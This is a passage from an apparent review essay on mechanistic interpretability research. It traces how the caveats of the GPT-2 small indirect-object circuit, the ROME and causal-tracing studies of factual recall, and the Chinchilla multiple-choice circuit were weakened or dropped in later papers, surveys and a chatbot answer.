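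Wang and colleagues did not claim to explain this. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Adding one ordinary sentence to the prompt had created a pattern found in neither the IOI sentences nor the three-name sentences, so they described it as "beyond the analysis" in their paper and suggested it for future work, which later researchers took up.

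Repetition is only a clue to the right answer. "Mary" is correct because John is giving the drink, and people seldom give drinks to themselves. One commenter on the companion post called the model's heuristic "wrong" for this reason and asked whether larger models learn the correct rule or just a more varied set of wrong ones. The paper could not answer that question because it studied only one small model.

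### What the authors said they did not understand

The paper's discussion lists three gaps in the explanation: why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, what the neuron blocks contribute, and the effect of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signal between components. The first gap is a problem because the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to favour "Mary". The paper explains what these heads copy but not how they find the second "John".

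They had also skipped some checks for lack of time. The names "duplicate-token head" and "induction head" are based mainly on where the heads attend and what they do with random text. For a full validation, the team would have wanted to examine the heads' parameters and confirm that they perform the named functions.

The most important reservation for anyone retelling the result appears in the companion post, not in the paper's discussion. The authors think it "probably true" that each template uses a subtly different circuit, and that theirs was the one most active across all the sentences. As evidence, they cite the logit difference's standard deviation of about 40%, which they cannot explain. If they are right, the circuit is a kind of average and might not describe exactly what happens on any one sentence.

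When a reader asked whether this meant the circuit was incomplete, the authors agreed that it was, in that it could not explain the full range of the model's outputs. They gave the example of a person who "decided to give a bone to" someone. A dog would be a plausible recipient of a bone, but a human name would be more likely if the object were a kiss. Additional components must bring in the object's meaning, and the team had always averaged over such differences. They still expected the circuits for particular sentences to be variations on the published one.

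Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later put the explanation through a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test takes information that the explanation implies is irrelevant at certain points in the model and replaces it with values from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should persist. Variengien first kept the paths between heads shown in the circuit diagram and let the neuron blocks operate freely along them. On average, 50% of the logit difference remained. In a second version, which allowed only direct interactions between heads in the circuit, 22% remained. The results varied so much between sentences that the preference for the right name probably disappeared or reversed in many of them.

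These figures are compatible with the 87% because they come from a stricter test. The 87% shows that the chosen heads, along with the neuron blocks, are nearly sufficient for the behaviour. Causal scrubbing also tests whether information travels between the heads by the routes in the diagram, and a good part of it apparently does not. Retellings that give 87% as the share of the behaviour that researchers "understand" therefore use the wrong number.

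The authors chose IOI because it looked easy to interpret, with clear steps and a clear answer, an approach they call "streetlight interpretability". They say IOI is probably not representative of how hard it is to interpret a model's other behaviours.

### The broader claims in the same paper

Anyone who reads only the title and abstract gets a more confident picture than the full paper gives. The title, *Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small*, does name the model, and "a circuit" leaves room for others. "In the wild" is easier to misread. The authors meant that they had studied a model trained on ordinary text, unlike the toy models used in earlier studies. A newcomer could easily suppose that they had also tested the model on natural writing, which they had not.

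In the abstract, the team says they explain "how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task". They don't indicate there that the data came from templates, though they do say that their tests "point to remaining gaps in our understanding". They open the discussion by saying that they "isolated, understood and validated" a set of heads in a circuit that identifies indirect objects. A few lines later they write that they do not understand several components. The two statements are consistent if "understood" means "understood in outline", but readers are likely to quote only the first.

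Wang and colleagues argue that a detailed study of one task in one model can reveal phenomena that are "likely to be found in broader circumstances", much as biologists learn from fruit flies or mice. They mean things like heads that pass on a location instead of a word, or heads that compensate for missing ones. They do not predict that the same 26-head circuit, or an equivalent, will appear in other models.

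The authors' first look at other models gave them reasons for caution. GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also had a small set of heads that directly influence the answer, but some of them attended to neither name, which suggested more complex behaviour. In the list of open problems that accompanies Nanda's walkthrough, the paper's co-author Arthur Conmy notes that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, does IOI by combining neuron blocks. Conmy also mentions a group of models from Stanford that all seemed to do it in the same way. Within weeks of the paper's release, its authors knew of one model of the same size that solved the task differently. They therefore had reason to doubt that their claim would hold if it were not limited to GPT-2 small.

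### Which abstract came first?

The paper's abstract exists in two versions, and the differences matter for judging later retellings. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads and introduce "a natural language task called indirect object identification". In the version on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2023, they give 28 heads and write that the task "requires logical reasoning". They also list "projections" among their methods, while the preprint abstract mentions only causal interventions. They used the 28-head wording again in the version they presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, another major conference.

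The version with 28 heads is almost certainly the older one. ICLR's *Author Guide (2022)* set deadlines of 21 September 2022 for abstracts and 28 September for full papers. NeurIPS (2022) suggested 22 September for workshop submissions and required decisions by 20 October, although its *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, where the team presented, was not held until 9 December. The preprint came out at the start of November. Nanda's page already describes a 26-head circuit and advertises a training programme with applications due by 13 November.

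These dates don't quite prove the order, because ICLR let authors revise their abstracts until 18 November. But if the preprint's wording came first, the team must have added two heads and a stronger description of the task after publishing the more careful version. It is much more likely that they revised the circuit and abstract during the autumn and the conference pages kept the old text.

ICLR's reviews did not prompt the removal of "logical reasoning", since the conference released them on 4 November, after the preprint was out. The reviewers did press for other changes. On the page of *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the commenter who had helped with the replies quotes a request from the programme chairs for a more critical discussion of the limitations and for changes to claims that the reviewers considered overstated.

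As the commenter remembers it, a reviewer also got the team to clarify the task. In early versions, the team wrote that the sentence about the store "should be completed with" Mary, which suggests that the model reliably produces the right name. But the team measured whether "Mary" scores higher than "John". GPT-2 small scores the right name higher on more than 99% of the test sentences, but gives it an average probability of only 0.49, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations.

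A later writer who mentions 28 heads has therefore not miscounted, and one who says the task requires logical reasoning may be repeating the authors' words. The authors removed that phrase from the preprint, but it still appears on ICLR's page.

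## 2022–2023: Factual recall in GPT models and multiple choice in Chinchilla

Two other studies from these years asked broader questions than Wang and colleagues, whose title names one small model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT models recall facts, and later writers cite it for the claim that language models store facts in the neuron blocks of their middle layers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They found the components that mattered for its multiple-choice answers, but could only partly explain what the most interesting ones do.

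### Causal tracing on one prompt

After "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next word is "Seattle". To find out which parts of a model matter for this prediction, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that uses random noise in place of a second sentence, and it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its internal state at every token and layer.
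2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored state at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that state is

P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

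A large effect means that the restored state carries information the model needs for the answer.

The team traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, already completed correctly. They took the facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset they had built, which covers about 34 kinds of relation, such as which sport someone plays. The noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Space Needle", brought part of this back:

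| What the team restored at the last subject token | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Whole state at layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Output of the neuron blocks in ten adjacent layers | 6.6 |
| Output of attention in ten adjacent layers | 1.6 |

The value in the first row is a little under half of what the noise had removed. The team restored neuron blocks ten layers at a time because restoring a single block had almost no effect. The result therefore applies to a range of layers and does not identify one block that holds the fact.

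In a further test, the team restored a state but froze that token's neuron blocks at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then stopped working, while restoring states in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. This suggests that the middle blocks turn information about the subject into something later layers can use.

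Meng and colleagues also published cases that don't fit the average. The decisive token for recalling the manufacturer of Windows Media Player was "Windows", not the last word. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was mainly "Madame", which looks more like a guess based on a French title than recall of a particular person. In another trace, the model's answer that someone played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

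The pattern looked similar in smaller GPT-2 models and in two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, however, attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token. The team thought attention might play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

### From "mediate" to "store"

A component mediates a prediction if the model uses its output to produce the answer, and it stores a fact if the fact is in its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Causal tracing changes activations, not weights, so it mainly supports claims about mediation. For example, the middle blocks might map the tokens of "Space Needle" to a particular landmark, and a later component might then supply the city. Restoring the blocks' output would bring back "Seattle" even though the blocks don't store the city.

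The shift to the stronger word, "storing", began in the original paper. Meng and colleagues write in their abstract that the middle blocks "mediate factual predictions". Four sentences later, they say their results confirm an important role for these blocks "in storing factual associations". Their evidence for storage comes from a second experiment, in which they changed the weights.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in one neuron block as a lookup table. Given a vector k that represents a subject, the matrix returns a vector v that represents something about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method has three steps:

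1. Average the block's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random lead-ins. This gives k.
2. Search for an output v that makes the model predict "Paris" while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v for k and disturbs other entries as little as possible.

The new matrix has the form

W′ = W + abᵀ, with W′k = v

where a and b are single vectors. The product abᵀ is the simplest kind of change to a matrix, which mathematicians call rank one.

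In 7,500 test edits of GPT-2 XL, the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one nearly every time, and on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it still favoured the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

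That inference assumes that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Tracing and editing also agreed only on average, which doesn't show that they agree on any particular fact. The team acknowledged that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" left the reverse statement unchanged.

### Does tracing predict where edits succeed?

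Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each of them, and used ROME to edit each at several of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

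If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, weakly opposite to this prediction. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

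ROME's scores varied too little across layers to correlate strongly with anything, averaging 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had plenty of room to improve the prediction, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

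The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with other measures of success, including success on paraphrases. However, Hase and colleagues warn that they used only short English prompts, a particular set of methods and models no larger than GPT-J.

They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries factual information while processing a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. They think tracing did reveal something about the role of the middle blocks, but that a successful edit may add no evidence about where a fact is stored.

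Part of this fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, the choice of middle layer shouldn't matter much. The conjecture doesn't explain why edits also succeed near the start and end of the network. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

The storage claim is hard to avoid, even in a paper whose conclusion separates tracing from storage. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" says that many GPT-J facts "appear to be stored" outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 16 to 20. It usually adds "as measured by Causal Tracing", but that phrase still treats tracing as a measure of storage.

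### How an edit can work where the fact is not

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave a more detailed explanation of the mismatch. They studied a finer kind of patching, which replaces only the part of a component's activation that lies along one direction v. With activations x_A and x_B from two prompts, patching from A into B gives

x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

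where v has length 1. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the model's answer, but is zero on both prompts. Let the activations be (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and let v point diagonally, along (1, 1). The patched activation is then (0, 1). The second number has become 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the model's answer may change.

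The patch has turned a difference that has no effect on the model's output into a signal that the model doesn't normally use. Someone who sees only the changed answer could wrongly conclude that the component normally carries the information. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They tested it on 40 pairs of facts from eight relations in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they searched for a direction in a neuron block that would swap the answer. The directions they found often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Patching the block's entire activation did almost nothing. A single block also had a negligible effect in the original tracing study, so this last result leaves open whether many blocks together hold the fact.

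Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch of this kind, a rank-one edit to the weights produces the same output from the block at that token. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact. In the longer preprint, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), they also closely imitated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with an intervention along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

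These layers begin just above layer 18, where ROME generalises best. The comparison did not include paraphrases or related facts. It shows how edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, but it doesn't show that the middle layers store nothing. Makelov and Lange don't regard the edits as fake, since an edit is supposed to change the model. In their view, the illusion lies in inferring from an edit's success that the edited layer stored the fact.

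### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that networks spread information over many neurons, and that it is normal for a direction to overlap partly with an ignored part. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, even the direction they regard as obviously genuine keeps only 20% of its effect once the ignored part is removed, so the test can reject good explanations.

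Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticised Makelov and colleagues' experiments. They argued that the factual recall search fitted one direction to one pair of facts, so the direction did little more than return the other prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues had found a direction in the eighth layer's neuron block that cut the logit difference by 46.7%, or by 13.5% without the ignored part. But it reversed the model's preference between the two names on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues read as a failure to find anything.

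The objection about single pairs is a good one if the aim is to learn how the model normally recalls facts. It matters less for the mismatch with editing, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact, and one direction that works for that fact is enough to make the edit possible.

In the preprint, Makelov and Lange also replaced the weights of the IOI neuron block with random numbers, which removed anything the block had learned. They could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was even stronger. This is hard to reconcile with reading a successful patch as a sign of learned information.

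The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and Lange thank Atticus Geiger in the preprint for pushing back on their framing, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version. The conference version concedes part of the criticism by saying that the illusion seems strongest when researchers fit a direction to a small dataset.

### Later descriptions of the storage claim

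These studies support the claim that middle MLP layers help GPT models recall facts on short prompts about a named subject. Successful edits to those layers don't prove that the facts are stored there. Some later papers stay within these limits and others go further, but the wording didn't get steadily bolder over time.

Two papers that report their own localisation experiments keep to describing recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a follow-up on a language model that is not a transformer, refers to "important states for factual recall". *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the middle and early blocks as playing "a decisive role in recalling" facts, and treats storage as an assumption behind the editing methods. Its authors used tracing to check whether the pattern also appeared in their own two-layer model before they edited it.

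The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) goes further, citing Meng and colleagues among studies that "have also shown" that knowledge is "stored in the middle-layer FF sub-layers", another name for neuron blocks. The sentence names no model and would be false if the result held only for the GPT models tested. It also presents a hypothesis as a finding. This added certainty is the main change, since Meng and colleagues had already written of storage in their own abstract. However, the survey introduces the topic by saying that understanding of storage and recall "remains incomplete", and adds that attention heads store knowledge too.

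The philosophy paper *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) keeps the claim tentative, saying that Meng and colleagues "suggest that facts are stored" in certain middle blocks. The paper uses the result to argue that some language models may have tacit knowledge, which requires one internal state to be the common cause of several related outputs. It calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. The argument may not need the storage claim, since a state can be a common cause without being the place where the fact is stored.

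The most recent papers use the strongest wording. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) says researchers moved on to editing "after identifying the facts stored by individual LLM MLPs" (MLP is the technical name for a neuron block). This contradicts the tracing evidence, in which the effects appeared only when the team restored several blocks together. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the same literature and counts editing studies, including ROME, as part of the "strong empirical evidence" that these blocks are "a locus of factual storage". "A locus" allows for others, and the paper also cites work that doesn't rely on editing. But Hase and colleagues had questioned whether an edit is evidence of storage more than three years earlier.

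The problem extends beyond factual recall. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that ablating a circuit shows an effect on the tested prompts, but "not yet a unique localisation".

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with topics from school biology to accounting. Each prompt gave four answers labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the model's next token should be a letter.

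Answering a multiple-choice question requires knowing the right answer and naming its letter. The Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters scored 32% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but only 26%, about the same as guessing, when it had to give the letter. The largest model scored 65% and 68% respectively. They studied only how the largest model gets from the right answer to its letter, and only on six topics where it did especially well.

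They first measured how much each component directly raises the logit of the correct letter relative to the other three. Over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 neuron blocks, out of 5,200 such components in the model, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The team then copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into the run on another with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

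The 80% figure leaves out components that work against the right answer and counts only direct effects on the output, which covers just the last stage of the circuit, so it is not a faithfulness score. It can miss components like one head in layer 24, which had a large overall effect mostly because it passes information about the correct answer to other heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller overall effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this.

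Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads into four rough groups by where they attend from the end of the prompt:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed label, whichever answer is right.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen an answer that the model has already reached.

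The team guessed the role of the amplification heads from their position and attention. They also traced some inputs to the correct-letter heads, but stressed that they had not validated every link in their circuit diagram.

### What happened when the labels changed

The correct-letter heads seemed most likely to use a general rule, so the team examined them more closely. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. For these heads, the team could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on the original questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represented a place in a list, so that a query for the third item, for example, would match the key at label C.

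If this were the whole explanation, the letters themselves shouldn't matter. The team tested it by changing the prompts and checking how well the reduced version of the heads' attention worked:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | As good as the heads' full attention |
| Other punctuation between answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
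| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and these heads seemed not to help |

The test with random letters is the most informative. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but the signal was weaker. This suggests that the heads use both an item's place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D. The test with numbers is less useful for judging the explanation, since there was little successful behaviour to explain.

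Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same circuit in artificial questions that asked only which option matched a given piece of text, so the result was not limited to MMLU. But these questions also used the labels A to D. They limited their conclusions about what the heads do to the kinds of prompt they had tested, and said they had no evidence about what these components do in ordinary text.

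### Two answers about scale

This study gives mixed evidence that circuit analysis scales. The methods for finding important components ran on a model far larger than any in earlier circuit studies and produced a short list. But the team only partly explained what those components compute, even for the heads they studied most. The work was also slow, and the team called for more of it to be automated.

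In their abstract, Lieberum and colleagues write that existing techniques "naturally scale to Chinchilla", but then report "mixed results" in understanding the correct-letter heads and call their explanation partial. Someone who stops after the first claim could easily report that circuit analysis scales. Their list of contributions includes the claim that the techniques can "identify and understand" the final components, which is bolder than the rest of the paper. In the conclusion, they describe their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

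Makelov and colleagues cite the study as one of several that used activation patching to find components involved in a behaviour, here answering multiple-choice questions. They leave out most of the study's scope, including the changed labels, but what they say is true and they make no claim about scale. They cite it again, with several others, for the claim that circuits often use only a small share of a model's components. The 45 components at the end of the Chinchilla circuit fit that claim, though the Chinchilla team had left most of the earlier stages unexplored.

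In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) writes that the study "found mixed evidence", that standard techniques transferred to the 70-billion-parameter model, and that understanding of the components "remained partial". His summary is only two short sentences and omits the task and the random letters, but it still distinguishes finding a component from understanding it.

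## 2022–2026: How papers, courses and chatbots retold the indirect-object circuit

In one paper, Venkatesh summarised the Chinchilla study fairly but described the indirect-object identification (IOI) circuit less carefully, writing that IOI "requires semantic name tracking across sentence structure". Wang and colleagues had explained GPT-2 small's success by a rule that discards repeated names, whatever the people in the sentence are doing. Since accuracy can vary within a paper, it makes more sense to compare passages than whole papers.

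The table below applies the five questions to ten passages, one from the original paper's introduction and nine from later works. Six of the nine come from four surveys: *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) and the survey by Barez and colleagues. Two come from research papers, one by Venkatesh and one by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, 2026). The ninth is a chatbot's answer from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The passages were chosen for variety, so they show what forms retellings take but not how common each form is.

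| Date | Passage | Model | Prompts | Share explained | Failed test | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wang and colleagues, introduction | GPT-2 small | Sample sentence | "The bulk" | Yes | "Performs" |
| 2024 | Bereska and Gavves | GPT-2, no size | "Narrow behaviors" | No | No | "Notable progress" |
| 2024 | *A Practical Review*, worked example | GPT-2 small | Sample sentence, synthetic data | Measures, no results | No | "Responsible for" |
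| 2024 | *A Practical Review*, on universality | "Multiple LMs" | No | No | No | "Identified" |
| 2026 | Yamagiwa and colleagues | GPT-2 small | "Specific input sentences" | No | No | "Identified" |
| March 2026 | Claude's answer, printed by Haklay and colleagues | No | No | No | No | "Directly copy" |
| May 2026 | Venkatesh | GPT-2 small | Sample sentence | No | No | "Requires" |
| July 2026 | Sawant and Krejčí | GPT-2 small | Sample sentence | No | No | "The full circuit" |
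| November 2026 | Barez and colleagues, on circuits | No | "A dataset of queries" | Measure, no result | No | "Sufficient to reproduce" |
| November 2026 | Barez and colleagues, on attention | No | No | No | No | "Primarily route" |

The nine later passages keep the model's name more often than other details of the experiment. Four name GPT-2 small, and a fifth names GPT-2 without the size. Three give a sample sentence. None mentions the 87% figure, the 15 templates or the circuit's failure on the hardest completeness test, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failure in their introduction.

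Two passages repeat the number of heads in the circuit, 26, but neither gives the total number in the model. The 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. The original paper gives 1.1% because the team counted each head separately at every position in the sentence.

Some retellings also leave out certain kinds of head. Sawant and Krejčí cite as examples the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads, which match the three steps of the published rule. Venkatesh lists name movers, backup name movers and inhibition heads. Neither source mentions the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely.

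Sawant and Krejčí's account of how they collected their material may help explain what they left out. For each study they recorded the models' architecture and scale, the technique, and whether the code was available. They had no field for the prompts or the test results, and they chose not to appraise the quality of each study, as is usual for a review that maps a research area.

### How the failed test disappears

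The worked example in *A Practical Review* is the most detailed of the later passages. The review is meant partly to teach new doctoral students, and it uses the IOI paper to take them through a circuit study step by step. It also includes two limits that the other later passages omit. The IOI team left the neuron blocks out of its analysis, and it treated the same head at different positions as separate components.

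The example then uses one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, to show how researchers test a guess about what a head does. Wang and colleagues saw that this head attends to the right name and guessed that it copies whatever name it attends to. To check, they took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

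The review's example lists faithfulness, minimality and completeness as criteria for evaluating the whole circuit but gives no results. It refers readers to an earlier section, which describes the completeness test as a comparison between the circuit and the full model "under random ablations". The circuit passed that test when Wang and colleagues ran it, but failed when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. A student who learns what completeness means from this review could easily conclude that the IOI circuit is complete.

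Sawant and Krejčí make that claim outright, writing that researchers causally described "the full circuit". This is worse than leaving out the scope, because it is false even for GPT-2 small on the original templates. They also credit the ACDC algorithm with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and greater-than. ACDC works backwards from the model's output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. An algorithm that reproduces a published circuit also reproduces its gaps, so its success can't show that the circuit was complete.

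The rest of their passage is more careful. Right after the phrase "the full circuit", they report that Mamba, a non-transformer model, solves IOI in a different way, and that a one-layer transformer with two heads can solve a purely symbolic version of the task. They also warn that the greater-than circuit can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting year ends in 00 or 01. But they don't mention anywhere in the passage that the explanation for GPT-2 small is incomplete.

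*A Practical Review* makes its clearest error about scope in the other passage, which cites Wang and colleagues among early studies that found certain heads "across multiple LMs". It credits them with finding duplicate-token heads, which they had studied only in GPT-2 small. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, but there they examined the heads that act directly on the output.

The phrase may refer to the whole list of studies, which includes the induction-head paper, which studied many models. The passage does describe the evidence on universality as mixed, and it cites later work that found heads for IOI emerging in models of different sizes. The claim may be right, but the IOI paper is not evidence for it.

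### From repeated names to meaning

Venkatesh keeps the model's name and gives a sample sentence, but describes the circuit's function differently. In this account, the model has to track two names and "determine their semantic roles", whereas induction is a mechanical copying operation. But the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses induction heads to help detect the repeated name, so the two overlap.

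The original paper may have encouraged this reading, because it describes the rule in two ways. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues call the task "linguistically meaningful" and say the rule is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Two sections later, they give the three steps that discard repeated names. Both rules give the same answer on every template, because the subject of the last clause is always the repeated name.

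The two rules give different answers for sentences where the team repeated the receiver's name, for example by adding that Mary had a good day. The subject of the last clause is still John, so the first rule gives "Mary", while the second discards both names. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name far more often in these sentences than in the originals. Neither rule fits this result exactly, but a model that identified the giver and the receiver should not have done so much worse.

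Sawant and Krejčí merge the two rules, writing that the model removes the names that are repeated "because they are the subjects performing the action". They keep the repetition but attribute it to grammar.

Completing the template sentences doesn't require working out that John is the one giving the drink, since GPT-2 small ranks the right name first in over 99% of them, apparently without doing so. "Requires" is therefore hard to defend even as a remark about the task rather than about GPT-2 small, although a person who explains why Mary gets the drink will mention that John is giving it.

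The wording also affects Venkatesh's later argument. The paper compares Pythia models with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of attention heads share some of their weights. Ablating one head did at least 80% of the possible damage to IOI in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models required ablating two to five heads. In the same test on random sequences with repeated tokens, the Qwen2.5 models required two to six ablations, and the two larger Pythia models required 22 and 28.

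Venkatesh argues that if a task with no semantic content shows the same pattern, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to name-tracking. This agreement is less informative if IOI in these models also depends on spotting repeated tokens, as it does in GPT-2 small, because the two tasks would then overlap. The paper's third task, recalling facts, doesn't have this problem and shows a similar difference between the two families, so the main finding doesn't depend on the description of IOI.

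### Retellings that claim less than the paper

Some later writers are more cautious than Wang and colleagues, who write in their abstract that their work "provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". That is a broad conclusion to draw from the smallest version of GPT-2. Venkatesh cites the same paper for the weaker claim that the approach has been productive on small models, and treats larger ones as an open question.

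Bereska and Gavves cite the indirect-object circuit as progress on "narrow behaviors", with the phrase in italics, and warn that comprehensive analysis of broader behaviours in large language models remains difficult. The original paper also uses the word "narrow", in the last paragraph of its discussion, where it describes detailed studies of single tasks as "highly detailed (though narrow) examples". Bereska and Gavves give no percentage or template, but their sentence doesn't imply that researchers understand how language models handle grammar.

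Barez and colleagues explain the most important limit best among the later passages in the table, although they don't name GPT-2 small. They write that researchers in such studies define a capability as a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A newcomer can infer from this that a different dataset might give a different circuit.

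They are less accurate about the aim, which they describe as finding "minimal sets" of components that can reproduce a behaviour. The IOI team did check that every head contributed something. But it kept 26 heads, even though half as many reproduced the behaviour more closely, because it wanted to include everything the model uses.

Elsewhere in the same survey, Barez and colleagues cite the IOI paper for the general statement that attention in transformers mainly moves and combines information across positions in the text. Two papers on particular heads could not establish this for all transformers, but the statement would be true even if the IOI circuit turned out to be wrong, because attention is the only component of a standard transformer that can move information between positions.

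Teaching material can also keep the caveats. The list of open problems that accompanies Nanda's video walkthrough mentions models that do indirect-object identification in other ways, which gives learners a reason not to generalise the circuit.

### Labels that became an answer key

Researchers also use the circuit as a standard for testing new methods. Yamagiwa and colleagues begin with a clear qualification: findings from selected sentences "depend on the particular inputs". Their own method uses no sentences at all. It compares the weights of two heads and measures how far the directions in which one head writes overlap with the directions from which a later head reads:

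overlap = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The angles θ measure how closely the two sets of directions line up. Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so the score runs from 0 (no shared directions) to 64 (complete overlap).

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the method by checking whether it links heads in the published IOI classes, and it did so more clearly than an older measure. One of the highest scores links an S-inhibition head to a name mover, as in the original diagram. This is useful support for that part of the circuit because the score doesn't depend on any template.

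A name like "S-inhibition head" describes what a head does in sentences about John and Mary, but in a list of weights it can look like a permanent property. Yamagiwa and colleagues partly avoided this by retesting and correcting some of the labels before using them, which most users of published labels don't do. They found many more previous-token and induction heads than the IOI paper lists, and labelled the highest-scoring ones. In their replication they also replaced one of the three published duplicate-token heads, head 10 in layer 0, with head 5 in the same layer, which scored higher.

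### Chatbots that have memorised the circuit

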